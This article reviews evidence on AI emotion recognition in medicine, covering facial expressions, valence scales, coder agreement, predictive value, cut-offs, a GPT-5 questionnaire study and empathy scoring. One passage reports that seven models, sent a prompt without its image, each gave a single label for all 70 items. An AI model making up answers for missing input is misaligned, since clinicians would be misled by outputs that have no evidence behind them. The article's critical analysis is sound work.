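Two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match give little support for the idea that real events produce clearer facial expressions than the photographs and film clips typical of laboratory studies. Only eight of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners and is supposed to reveal genuine happiness. All eight in the first study did so while interacting with other people. Barrett and colleagues report that contact with an audience predicted these smiles better than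 happiness did, and a patient in a consultation always has an audience.

Some emotions may have no distinctive facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, a 2026 paper, lists jealousy, envy and regret among them, and notes that pride and shame are expressed through the body instead. It argues that whether an emotion has a visible expression depends on the benefits and disadvantages, over human evolution, of displaying it to others. A patient who regrets putting off a scan may therefore show no sign of that regret on video.

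Evidence for universal expressions often comes from posed expressions. Ekman asked people in a remote community in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for instance, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions "with high accuracy", according to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review. Barrett and colleagues report more mixed figures. American students chose the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness and 68% for sadness, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing among the six options would give about 17%.

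Posed expressions also show what people believe an emotion looks like, which may differ from what their faces do when they feel it. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes research in which even professional actors departed from the predicted faces, using a variety of faces for the same emotion and similar faces for different ones.

### What else produces the same face

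A scowl can come from anger, confusion or concentration. People also produce Duchenne smiles when they aren't happy, often to show friendliness or submission. Barrett and colleagues could not calculate how often people make the predicted faces without feeling the emotion, because most studies don't report it. That rate matters as much as the rates Durán and Fernández-Dols provide for how often the emotion occurs with the predicted face.

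Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clips of patients, and the patient feels afraid in 100 of them. If the face predicted for fear appears in 13% of those clips and 2% of the other 900, it appears in 13 clips of patients who are afraid and 18 of patients who are not. So only 13 of the 31 clips with that face (42%) show someone who is afraid. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

| Frightened patients who show the face | Other patients who show the face | Chance that a patient with the face is afraid |
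|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2% | 42% |
| 13% | 5% | 22% |
| 23% | 2% | 56% |
| 23% | 5% | 34% |

The 13% and 23% are averages across six emotions, so the true rates for fear may differ, and the other figures are invented. But even in the best case here, a patient with a fearful face is only slightly more likely than not to be afraid, and 77 of the 100 frightened patients don't show fear on their faces.

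In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) applied machine learning to recordings of real life and found that 16 expressions accompany similar occasions, such as weddings and sporting competitions, in different cultures. This is good evidence that people's faces respond to events in similar ways across cultures. It doesn't show what each person felt, since a wedding guest may smile out of joy or good manners.

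Context changes what observers perceive. Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, describe an experiment in which people saw only the faces of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. They couldn't tell whether the faces were positive or negative until they also saw the players' bodies. In another experiment, observers were more likely to call a face disgusted when it appeared beside rubbish than beside flowers, even though they had been told to ignore the background. Software that crops the picture to the face discards this context.

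However, a model given context may rely on it instead of the face. If the context includes bad news the patient has just received, the model may output "sad" whatever the patient's face shows. The label would often be right, but the doctor would learn nothing new about the patient from it. Researchers can check for this by hiding the face and seeing whether the label changes.

### Why success on posed photographs settles little

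General AI models can recognise posed expressions well. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three of them on NimStim, a standard set of 672 photographs in which 43 actors pose eight expressions: happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted, surprised, calm and neutral. eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* gives the scores, including Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

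| Model | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Experimental | 84% | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 0.70 |

GPT-4o and Gemini did about as well as human judges overall, and accuracy did not differ significantly by the actors' sex or race. Fear was the hardest expression, and the models misclassified it as surprise in 36% to 52% of cases. All three models are now several generations old, so these results don't show the limit of what AI can do with such photographs.

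The correct answer in this test was the expression the actor posed, whether or not the actor felt the emotion. The test therefore supports only the premise that models can detect the predicted expressions. It does not show how often frightened people make a fearful face, or how often people who are not frightened make one.

Photographs of this kind are also unusually clear. For the Warsaw Set of Emotional Facial Expression Pictures, another standard collection, the researchers selected 30 people from 120 applicants, partly for their acting experience, and kept the pictures on which independent judges agreed most. In *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*, Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues (2026) ran several kinds of software on this collection and three others. Average recall, the share of examples that software labels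 correctly, was about 72% on the still photographs but below 30% on videos of actors speaking. FaceReader 10, a later version of the program that Skiendziel and colleagues tested, did worse than guessing on one of the two video collections.

Salas-Cáceres and colleagues describe the videos as more natural, but the people in them were still acting. The drop in accuracy therefore comes from moving from one kind of acting to another, and moving from acting to real emotion could reduce it further. The vision-language models in the study included small ones such as SmolVLM and PaliGemma, so the best current models may do better than these figures suggest.

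Newer models don't always score as high as GPT-4o did on NimStim, although the images differ. In 2026, AIMultiple, a consultancy, tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, on 70 images of faces. In an early run, the models it accessed directly through their makers scored between 51% and 63%. When the consultancy sent the prompt without an image, seven models each gave a single label for all 70 items. Claude Fable 5 declined to guess, which is what a clinic would want when a camera fails.

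People also have difficulty reading unposed or less standardised faces. In *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions*, a 2021 study, human raters called faces neutral much more often when the expressions were not standardised. Software that matches human observers on such faces may only reproduce their uncertainty.

### Valence and arousal scales

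Some researchers rate emotion on two scales instead of sorting it into categories. Valence runs from negative to positive, and arousal, also called activation, runs from calm to excited. With these scales, raters don't have to force an unusual emotion into the nearest category, and they can record gradual change during a visit. But the scales lose distinctions that matter in care. A frightened patient who may need reassurance and an angry patient who may need an apology may both be rated as having very negative valence and high arousal.

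The scales also do not remove the gap between perceived and felt emotion. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on MuSE, a collection of 273 spoken monologues whose speakers had also rated themselves. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 when they have no relationship.

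| Model and scale | Agreement with observers | Agreement with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Voice model (WavLM), activation | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Transcript model (Longformer), valence | 0.62 | 0.32 |

This is firmer evidence than the robot experiments give, because both sets of ratings concern the same recordings. The voice model could estimate how excited people sounded but not how excited they felt, and the observers also had difficulty judging felt excitement. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the observers' ratings over each monologue, agreement with the speakers' own ratings was −0.18 for activation and 0.35 for valence. The transcript model came about as close to the speakers' valence ratings as the observers did.

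Agreement between speakers and observers was much higher in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is because the actors rated themselves after watching their recordings. The actors could see their own faces as observers did, so their ratings may partly reflect perceived emotion. A clinic that asks patients to label their own videos could have the same problem.

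When speakers talked about things of great personal significance, the language model gpt-oss-20B reached 0.8 for valence on MuSE, compared with roughly zero for unimportant topics. This result is more encouraging for medicine, because patients often talk about things that matter a great deal to them. However, the same model also judged which topics were significant, and the researchers hand-checked only a random 10% of those judgements for obvious errors. Someone would have to repeat the test with patients and human ratings of significance.

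### When the words and the face disagree

A difference between what patients say and how they look might reveal a feeling that neither reveals alone. In *E-THER*, Tahir, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built a dataset to train AI on such mismatches. A clinical psychologist held 18 recorded sessions with 18 people aged 19 to 72, about five hours in all. The team divided the conversations into 789 pairs of turns, and three trained raters marked whether the client's words matched their facial expression. They found a mismatch in 161 pairs (20.4%).

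The raters used two categories of mismatch. "Minimizing" means that the face suggests stronger emotion than the words express, and "contradiction" means that the face and words convey opposite emotions, as when someone looks happy while describing a sad event. A clinical psychologist reviewed 100 of the pairs and agreed with the raters on whether there was a mismatch in 92 of them (kappa = 0.76). Agreement on the type of mismatch was lower, at 77.1%.

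The categories are less clear than these figures suggest. Tahir and colleagues illustrate minimizing with a client who talks about distress while keeping a mostly neutral face, which is the reverse of their definition. If the results from Durán and Fernández-Dols hold in therapy, a neutral face during real distress is also common. Labelling it a mismatch assumes that distress normally shows in the face.

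The dataset pairs each client turn with a single video frame, so a blink or the shape of a mouth in mid-word could affect how the face looks. The raters, not the clients, decided what counted as a mismatch between a client's words and facial expression, so the labels can't establish which of the two was closer to what the client felt.

Tahir and colleagues trained vision-language models on 16 of the conversations and used the other two to compare them with GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The trained VideoLLaVA scored 91.8 for "empathic authenticity", against 72.0 for GPT-4V. This score is based on the wording of the model's replies, partly on whether they contain phrases such as "right" and "okay", so a high score doesn't mean a model can spot a mismatch. The training gave extra weight to mismatched turns, but removing the extra weight made no statistically significant difference to any of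 VideoLLaVA's four main scores.

Even a system that perfectly detected mismatches between patients' words and facial expressions would miss some of the patients who most need attention. A frightened man who smiles before his operation and says he feels fine would show no mismatch.

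## What counts as a correct label

If a frightened man smiles before his operation, most observers would judge the label "happy" to be correct, but he would not. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference standard, which is the answer the researchers scored the label against. In *SocialLM*, Bedmutha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested language models on transcripts of primary care visits. They acknowledge that a correct prediction in their work means agreement with expert coders, not objective truth.

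Researchers have five main standards to choose from, and none of them supports all three claims about an emotion.

| Reference standard | What it records | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd annotators | Impressions of untrained people who watch or read a clip | Perceived emotion |
| Trained coders | Muscle movements (FACS) or impressions of mood (RIAS) | Shown expression with FACS, perceived emotion with RIAS |
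| The clinician | The impression of someone in the room who may know the patient | Perceived emotion |
| The patient's self-report | The patient's own account | Felt emotion |
| Physiological signals | Heart rate, breathing, sweating | None of the three by themselves |

Crowd annotators are the cheapest source of labels. Averaging their labels cancels out individual mistakes, but not a bias they share. Physiological signals are the weakest standard for a named emotion, given the variation that Barrett and colleagues describe, even though they seem the most objective. A fever or a flight of stairs can also raise a patient's pulse. A heart monitor could help confirm that a patient was agitated at a given minute, but it could not show whether the patient was afraid or angry.

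A patient's self-report also has to cover the same moment as the label. A survey about the whole visit can't confirm a label on the seventh minute, so researchers may ask patients to watch the recording and say what they felt at each point. This takes longer than a survey.

### How far trained coders agree

If trained coders can't agree, their ratings are a poor standard. The simplest check is to have two people code the same recordings and count how often they match. In *An Evaluation of Patient-Physician Communication Style During Telemedicine Consultations*, RIAS coders rated qualities such as anxiety, distress and sympathy from 1 to 6. Two coders independently rated a random fifth of the sample and agreed 87% to 100% of the time, depending on which quality they were rating.

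Percentages like these can be misleading when most ratings are the same. Suppose two coders each mark distress in 5% of slices, entirely at random. They will still agree on 90.5% of the slices (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), because both leave most of them unmarked. Cohen's kappa subtracts this lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 95% of slices, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. In 1,000 slices, each coder would have marked 50, but only 25 slices would have been marked by both. By the usual convention, which *Communicating with people living with dementia who are nonverbal* sets out, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

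In a study of counselling for veterans, *Adaptation of the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code to Identify Client Language*, raters' empathy scores were always within one point of each other, and most were 4 or 5. But the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between sessions with the differences between raters, was below 0.40, which the researchers class as poor. They point out that the correlation may be too harsh when ratings cluster like this. Still, if ratings barely differ between sessions, a model trained on them can't learn to distinguish those sessions.

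Coders agree more on defined events than on overall impressions. In the Verona coding system, a "concern" is an unpleasant emotion that the patient puts into words, and a "cue" is a hint at one. Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, used the system to code medical students' conversations with simulated patients (people trained to play a patient). Their two coders reached a kappa of 0.87 on cues and concerns and 0.80 on the students' responses. A similar study, *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns*, found a kappa of 0.78 in its first agreement check. Its coders disagreed mainly over whether a remark was a concern or one particular type of cue, and they agreed more after discussing the definitions in detail.

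Judging quality is harder. In *How to assess communication skills?*, raters scoring how well clinicians named or understood patients' emotions gave the same score only 33% of the time, with an intraclass correlation of 0.64. In *Improving international medical students' communication skills in psychosomatic care*, chance-corrected agreement on students' empathy was 0.54.

The Verona figures probably overstate how well coders would do in an ordinary clinic. Hepner and colleagues based theirs on five videos of simulated patients, whom they had trained in how many cues and concerns to mention and how to express them. Some of the cues real patients give will be subtler.

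Agreement also varies by emotion. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Depression in People With Advanced Dementia*, four observers rated the participants, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74 for sadness, 0.61 for anxiety and 0.45 for lack of interest. One observer consistently disagreed with the rest, and agreement rose when the researchers excluded that person's ratings. Researchers who use a single coder cannot tell whether that coder's ratings differ from those other coders would give.

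If two trained coders agree at 0.54, a model that agrees with one of them at 0.50 is doing nearly as well as the other coder, while a model that agrees with one of them at 0.90 has probably learned that coder's habits. Coders can also pass habits on. The recordings that Bedmutha and colleagues used are about two decades old and had no written guide to the emotional ratings. New coders learned from earlier ones until they agreed well enough, so the meaning of a label such as "distress" may have drifted even if coders agreed closely at every stage.

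### How well people read what someone else feels

Clinicians vary in how accurately they read patients. According to *Interpersonal accuracy in the clinical setting* (2016), patients of more accurate clinicians are more satisfied and more likely to follow their treatment.

The psychologist Judith Hall and her colleagues developed the Test of Accurate Perception of Patients' Affect (TAPPA) to measure how well people recognize patients' thoughts and feelings. They filmed real patients during ordinary medical visits. Each patient then watched the video and identified what they had been thinking and feeling at the time. People who take the test watch the patients on video and judge what each one was thinking or feeling, and the patient's own account is the correct answer.

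*Clinically Relevant Correlates of Accurate Perception of Patients' Thoughts and Feelings* (2015) reports how nursing students, medical students, hospital residents and undergraduates scored on the test. Nursing students with more clinical coursework scored higher, as did clinicians who more strongly favoured discussing patients' emotional and social concerns. Simulated patients gave medical students who scored well higher ratings for interpersonal skill. This is good evidence that the test measures something relevant to care. But correlations only compare people with one another, and they would look the same if everybody missed most of what patients felt.

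An earlier study with a similar method does give an absolute score, which is low. For *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (2007), Hall and Schmid Mast filmed pairs of students arguing about which movies of the past decade had been most influential. Afterwards the students watched the recording and stopped it wherever they remembered having a thought or feeling, such as "bored" or "beaten". The researchers told them not to report anything that occurred to them only while watching. This should reduce the risk that they judged their own faces as an observer would, as the actors in IEMOCAP may have done.

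Another 197 students, with no special training, then guessed what six of the people on film had been thinking or feeling in 16 short excerpts. Two coders gave each guess between 0 and 2 points for how closely it matched the person's own account. The average total was 6.87 out of 32, or about 21%. The task was hard because the students had to find their own words instead of choosing from a list, and some of them had only a transcript or a silent video. Their score can't be compared directly with a model's score for picking one of six emotions.

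The words helped the students most, followed by tone of voice. Silent video helped least, though it was better than nothing. When the students were asked only about feelings, they seemed to pay more attention to what they saw and less to the words. Crowd annotators told to "label the emotion" may do the same, so it would be worth testing different instructions before paying for thousands of labels. A patient in pain may show more on the face than a student talking about films, so the order could be different in a clinic.

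Doctors are also imperfect judges of how other people feel. In *Physicians' interactions with peers*, Klumb and colleagues (2018) had 36 physicians in Swiss intensive-care units rate their own state and their colleague's during 272 shift handovers. Resident physicians were moderately successful at judging how their colleague felt. They may do worse with patients, whom they often know less well.

A clinician's rating is an even weaker standard when it concerns the clinician's own behaviour. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* covers 41 consultations about advanced breast cancer. Patients rated their clinician's empathy at 85 out of 100 on average, while clinicians rated their own at 62. The study found no statistically significant relationship between the two sets of ratings, though with only 41 consultations it could have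 missed a weak one. Still, software trained on the clinicians' ratings would learn something quite different from what the patients experienced.

### Measuring accuracy when distress is rare

Once researchers have chosen a standard, they need a way to score the model against it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 three-minute slices of consultations, and trained coders hear distress in 50 of them (5%). That share is realistic. In *Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals from the Content of Clinical Conversations* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2024), coders rated each of seven qualities, including patient distress, above average in only about 2% to 8% of slices.

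The model's sensitivity is the share of distressed slices it flags, and its specificity is the share of other slices it does not flag. Suppose both are 0.66, which is about the best balanced accuracy any single model reached for patient distress in the tests by Bedmutha and colleagues.

| | Distress | No distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 323 | 356 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 627 | 644 |
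| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all slices that the model gets right, which is 33 plus 627, or 66%. Software that never flagged anything would get 95% right without finding a single distressed patient. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks the two more sensibly. The model scores 0.66, while the software would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

To judge how far to trust a flag, staff need the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, rather than balanced accuracy. Here it is 33 out of 356, or about 9%, so someone checking the flags would go through about 11 slices to find one with distress. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged slices that contain no distress, is 97%, which is only slightly above the 95% of all slices that contain no distress.

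Models with the same balanced accuracy can produce very different numbers of flags. The first three rows of the next table all have a balanced accuracy of 0.66. The last row shows the effect of much better sensitivity and specificity, using the values that *Coding the negative emotions of family members and patients* gives for the Chinese version of the Verona system.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Slices flagged | Correct flags | Positive predictive value |
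|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.42 | 596 | 45 | 8% |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 356 | 33 | 9% |
| 0.42 | 0.90 | 116 | 21 | 18% |
| 0.96 | 0.99 | 58 | 48 | 83% |

When distress is rare, specificity has the greatest effect on how reliable a flag is, because most slices contain no distress and any of them could be flagged wrongly. Predictive value also depends on how common distress is in a given clinic. If 200 in 1,000 slices contained distress, the model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.66 would be right in 132 of its 404 flags, or 33%. A hospital that tests software on a cancer ward can't assume that the flags will be as reliable in routine check-ups.

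This problem also occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues' best model had an average accuracy of about 90% across 17 qualities. For four of the rarer ones, including patients' nervousness and irritation, its area under the precision-recall curve was below 0.1 on hand-made transcripts. This measure is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all possible cut-offs, so most flags for those qualities would have been wrong. Each of the four was present in fewer than 10% of slices, so software that never flagged them would have been over 90% accurate.

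### Why the cut-off matters

Many models produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a score counts as a flag. Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which doesn't require a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

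Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 openly available language models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters. Each one read 189 interviews, and Lin compared its ratings with the participants' own answers to the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of depressive symptoms. Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had almost identical AUCs in their typical set-ups, but their flags were very different.

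| Per 100 people, 30 of whom screen positive on the PHQ-8 | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive screens missed | 14 | 1 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 36% |

A clinic comparing these models by AUC would see practically no difference, but one would miss nearly half the people who screened positive, and the other would flag most of the people who screened negative.

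Even trivial details of the set-up changed who was flagged. In prompts that had the model answer with letters, reversing the letters so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" typically shifted the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in symptom scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. Raters whose eight symptom scores were consistent with one another were no better at identifying depression than the others.

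Depression is a condition that lasts for weeks, not a passing emotion. When Lin used local data, the questionnaire answers of 40 participants, to reset the cut-offs, average accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75%. The chance that two raters would disagree about a person fell from 40% to 20%. Larger models ranked people better than smaller ones but were no better at setting the cut-off, so a clinic would have to check the cut-off with its own patients whichever model it bought.

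### GPT-5 against patients' questionnaires

*Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (Chen, Mau and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, most directly tests whether a model can recover a patient's own account from an ordinary consultation. It uses 439 transcripts, produced by an ambient scribe from 134 hours of talk with three ear, nose and throat specialists and one radiation oncologist. For 245 of the throat visits, the team also had 273 patient-reported outcome measures covering problems with voice, cough or swallowing, which patients had usually completed shortly before seeing the doctor. Each measure had ten items, which patients scored from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse symptoms.

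GPT-5 was told to read each transcript and estimate the patient's answer to each item, leaving the item blank if the transcript contained no direct evidence. It left 63.0% of the 2,730 items blank.

For the rest, the researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which suits a scale because it penalises a near miss less than a wide one. In the version they used, the penalty is the square of the gap, so an estimate one point out costs 1 and an estimate three points out costs 9:

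weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

| Questionnaire | Items | Left blank | Weighted kappa | Average error, in points | Patients' scores minus GPT-5's, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 1,660 | 65.7% | 0.488 | 1.04 | 0.43 |
| Cough | 480 | 67.1% | 0.527 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Swallowing | 590 | 52.0% | 0.539 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| All | 2,730 | 63.0% | 0.508 | 1.01 | 0.39 |

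An overall weighted kappa of 0.508 means the model's errors, weighted by size, were about half what chance would produce. The model was typically off by a full point on a five-point scale, and it tended to underestimate the severity of symptoms. Patients may have played down their symptoms in front of the doctor, or the model may have scored too cautiously. Chen and colleagues could not tell which mattered more.

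To check whether GPT-5 had misread the transcripts, one of the researchers spent about 13 hours reviewing 120 items and judged that the transcript supported every score and every blank. Yet on the items the model did score in that sample, its scores still differed from the patients' answers by 1.1 points on average. This suggests that much of the gap comes from what patients left unsaid. The perfect result is weak evidence, however, because only one person did the check, and they assessed the model's answers instead of scoring the transcripts from scratch. The same model did well when the answer was in the conversation itself. When it divided visits into phases such as history, examination and plan, the reviewer found 94.8% of 212 phases correct.

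The questionnaire items closest to emotion were often the ones that patients and doctors didn't discuss, which may be the study's most important result for emotion labels. In the voice questionnaire, GPT-5 found evidence less often for items about feeling handicapped or left out of conversations than for items such as difficulty being heard. Embarrassment about coughing and enjoyment of eating were among the items most often left blank.

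The study has clear limits as evidence about emotion recognition. The questionnaires measure throat symptoms and their effects on daily life, not emotions during the visit. The model had only text, so it could not use a hoarse voice or a wince. All the visits with questionnaires came from ear, nose and throat care. Transcription errors may account for some of the blanks, but the team had no verified transcripts with which to measure them. The timing of the questionnaires could also matter, because a doctor who has just read that a patient is embarrassed by a cough may not ask about it, and the transcript would then contain less evidence than one from a visit without a questionnaire. Models newer than GPT-5 might more accurately score the symptoms patients mention, but they would still have to guess at those nobody mentioned.

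## Empathy in the clinician's behaviour and in the patient's experience

Empathy is harder to score than a behaviour such as coughing because it involves two people. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that her cancer has come back. The doctor may feel some of her fear, may realise that she is thinking about her children, and may say so. She may or may not leave feeling understood. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a tired doctor can say kind words out of habit, and a doctor close to tears can hide it and seem cold.

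Surchat, Carrard and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of physician empathy on patient outcomes*, distinguish affective empathy (feeling what the patient feels), cognitive empathy (knowing what the patient feels) and behavioural empathy (responding with compassion). *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, a study of the CARE questionnaire in Japan, cites two definitions that don't require affective empathy. Hojat and colleagues regard empathy in medicine mainly as understanding. Mercer and Reynolds define it as the ability to understand the patient, communicate that understanding and check its accuracy, and act on it helpfully.

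Software has trouble judging whether a clinician's empathy is accurate. A doctor who tells a frightened patient "You must be so angry" sounds empathic but has misread her, and a model that detects empathic phrases would miss the mistake.

| Part of empathy | Usual measure | What a recording contains |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling with the patient | The clinician's answers to a questionnaire | Indirect signs at most |
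| Understanding the patient | A test with known answers | Only what the clinician says or does about it |
| Expressing that understanding | Observers' coding | The behaviour itself |
| Being experienced as empathic | The patient's answers to a questionnaire | Indirect signs at most |

### How observers and patients score empathy

Besides using RIAS coders' overall ratings, researchers can count empathic statements. Surchat and colleagues counted four kinds: naming or interpreting the patient's emotion, showing concern, reassuring, and telling the patient that a feeling is understandable. They divided the counts by the total number of statements. The drawback is that a doctor who says "don't worry" ten times scores higher than one who makes a single well-judged remark.

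In the Verona system, coders find each cue or concern the patient expresses, then classify the clinician's next response by whether it refers explicitly to what the patient said and whether it leaves space for the patient to say more. If a patient says "I lie awake thinking about it", the question "What goes through your mind?" is explicit and leaves space. "Mm-hm" leaves space without being explicit. "Worry often disturbs sleep, so try going to bed later" is explicit but leaves no space.

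The CARE measure instead uses the patient's ratings of the doctor. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* lists its ten questions, which cover how good the doctor was at, for example, "really listening", "fully understanding your concerns" and "explaining things clearly". Each answer scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total of 10 to 50. According to *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients*, the questionnaire dates from 2004 and has an internal reliability of 0.93, so patients who give high marks on one question tend to give them on the rest. The ten questions may all capture one quality, or patients may answer them all from a general liking for the doctor. A model trained to predict CARE scores could also learn to detect clear explanations, which help patients but aren't what most people mean by empathy.

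### How weakly observers and patients agree

Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, compared patients' ratings with observers' ratings for 56 filmed consultations in England. Patients rated the doctor straight afterwards on seven questions, including whether the doctor listened and treated them "with care and concern". Four physicians who taught communication skills then scored each video. Both scales cover communication as a whole, not just empathy.

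The correlation was 0.29, so the two sets of scores shared only about 8% of their variance (0.29²). With so few consultations, it narrowly missed statistical significance. Correcting for disagreement among the four raters raised the correlation only to 0.33, so that disagreement explains little of the mismatch between the scores. The researchers had deliberately included the 28 consultations with the lowest patient scores, which should have made a link easier to find.

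| Trained raters' score | Patients who scored the doctor below 75 out of 100 | Patients who scored the doctor 75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 11 | 8 |
| Middle third | 4 | 15 |
| Highest third | 3 | 15 |

Patients mostly agreed with the raters about good consultations but were divided about poor ones. Burt and colleagues suggest that some patients may be reluctant to criticise their doctor. Of the 56 patients, 21 gave full marks, while the raters' median was 4.3 out of 10. But the patients may also have known things that the raters didn't, such as how the doctor had treated them over the years. Both sets of scores can be right, because the raters judged whether the doctor followed good practice, while the patients judged how the doctor's behaviour felt to them.

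Averaging each doctor's scores over many patients may help. In a simulation by Burt and colleagues, the correlation rose to 0.97 when each doctor's score came from 30 patients. The simulation assumed that a doctor communicates equally well in every consultation and that better communication raises patients' scores, so it does not show that real scores would behave this way. A hospital would still have better grounds for comparing doctors' averages over many visits than for labelling a single visit "unempathic".

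Patients' ratings of a clinician can also improve when an observer's don't. *Training residents in patient-centred communication and empathy* (Noordman, Post and colleagues, 2019) followed nine Dutch hospital residents who began a three-day course, seven of whom finished it. Patients' CARE scores for the residents rose significantly, but an observer's scores for their communication skills, which included empathy, did not. The observer did find the residents' computer use less intrusive after the course, so perhaps patients felt better understood by a doctor who looked at the screen less. However, different patients rated the residents before and after the course, and there was no comparison group, so the training may not have caused the rise in CARE scores.

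Patients don't always prefer the responses that a textbook would recommend. Kuchinad, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Which clinician responses to emotion are associated with more positive patient experiences*, used the Verona system to compare visits by 69 patients who rated their care as poor with visits by 69 who rated it highly. Giving information or advice in reply to an emotion was associated with high ratings (odds ratio 1.91, where 1 means no association), and neutral or passive responses were associated with low ones (0.59). Explicit responses that closed the subject were also associated with high ratings, while non-explicit responses that left room for the patient to say more were associated with low ones.

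Kuchinad and colleagues conclude that patients may want a doctor to engage with what they said, whether or not the doctor expresses empathy. Or the satisfied patients may have had problems that were easier to answer with advice. Either way, if a developer decides in advance that leaving patients space to talk is empathic and giving advice is not, the system could mark down the doctors whom patients like.

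Clinicians' ratings of their own empathy are no substitute for patients' ratings, as the advanced cancer consultations suggested. *Physicians’ self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients’ assessments* (51 physicians and 945 patients) and *Empathy in Practice* (200 encounters) both found no significant correlation between doctors' ratings of their own empathy and their patients' ratings of it. This may be partly because the questionnaires ask doctors about their general attitudes and patients about one doctor's behaviour. But *agreement of physician and patient ratings of communication*, a review of communication ratings more broadly, also found no correspondence in ten of 17 studies.

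### Language models that read transcripts

Bedmutha and colleagues tested language models on transcripts of 91 primary care visits recorded between 2002 and 2006, divided into 508 slices. Coders had rated 20 social signals, including the clinician's empathy. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on these ratings, and gave larger models written instructions without further training. They compared the two approaches, and also compared accuracy by patients' race.

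| Balanced accuracy | Average of 20 signals | Clinician empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.753 | 0.785 |
| Best prompted model | 0.588 | 0.629 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Empathy was easier to detect than the average signal for both, and easier than patient distress, on which the best model reached only about 0.66. Clinicians express some of their empathy in words, whereas patients may not mention their distress.

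As with distress, most flags would be wrong if marked empathy is uncommon. Suppose coders hear it in 100 of 1,000 slices, and each model is equally accurate on slices with and without it. BERT would flag 79 of the 100 slices correctly and another 194 wrongly, so 29% of its flags would be right. The prompted model would flag 63 correctly and 334 wrongly, so 16% of its flags would be right. A researcher could use BERT to choose which slices to watch, but neither model would give a manager a fair basis for judging a doctor.

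The smaller model probably did better because it was trained on examples of what these coders called empathic. That advantage may not carry over to a clinic whose coders use the word differently. The prompted models also predate current ones, which could score higher than 0.629 with prompting alone.

Newer results are better, but they come from different kinds of conversation. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports intraclass correlations with human annotators of 0.60 to 0.75 for components of therapists' empathy and 0.81 for rapport. *Artificial Authority* describes an earlier test on 859 text-based therapy sessions, in which GPT-4's ratings of the counsellor-client relationship correlated at about 0.50 with experts' ratings. Detailed scoring guidelines raised the models' correlations by about 24% on average, so a poor result may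 sometimes reflect a vague prompt. Therapists and clients talk about feelings for much of a session, whereas in an ordinary medical visit an empathic remark may last three seconds, between a question about tablets and a blood pressure reading.

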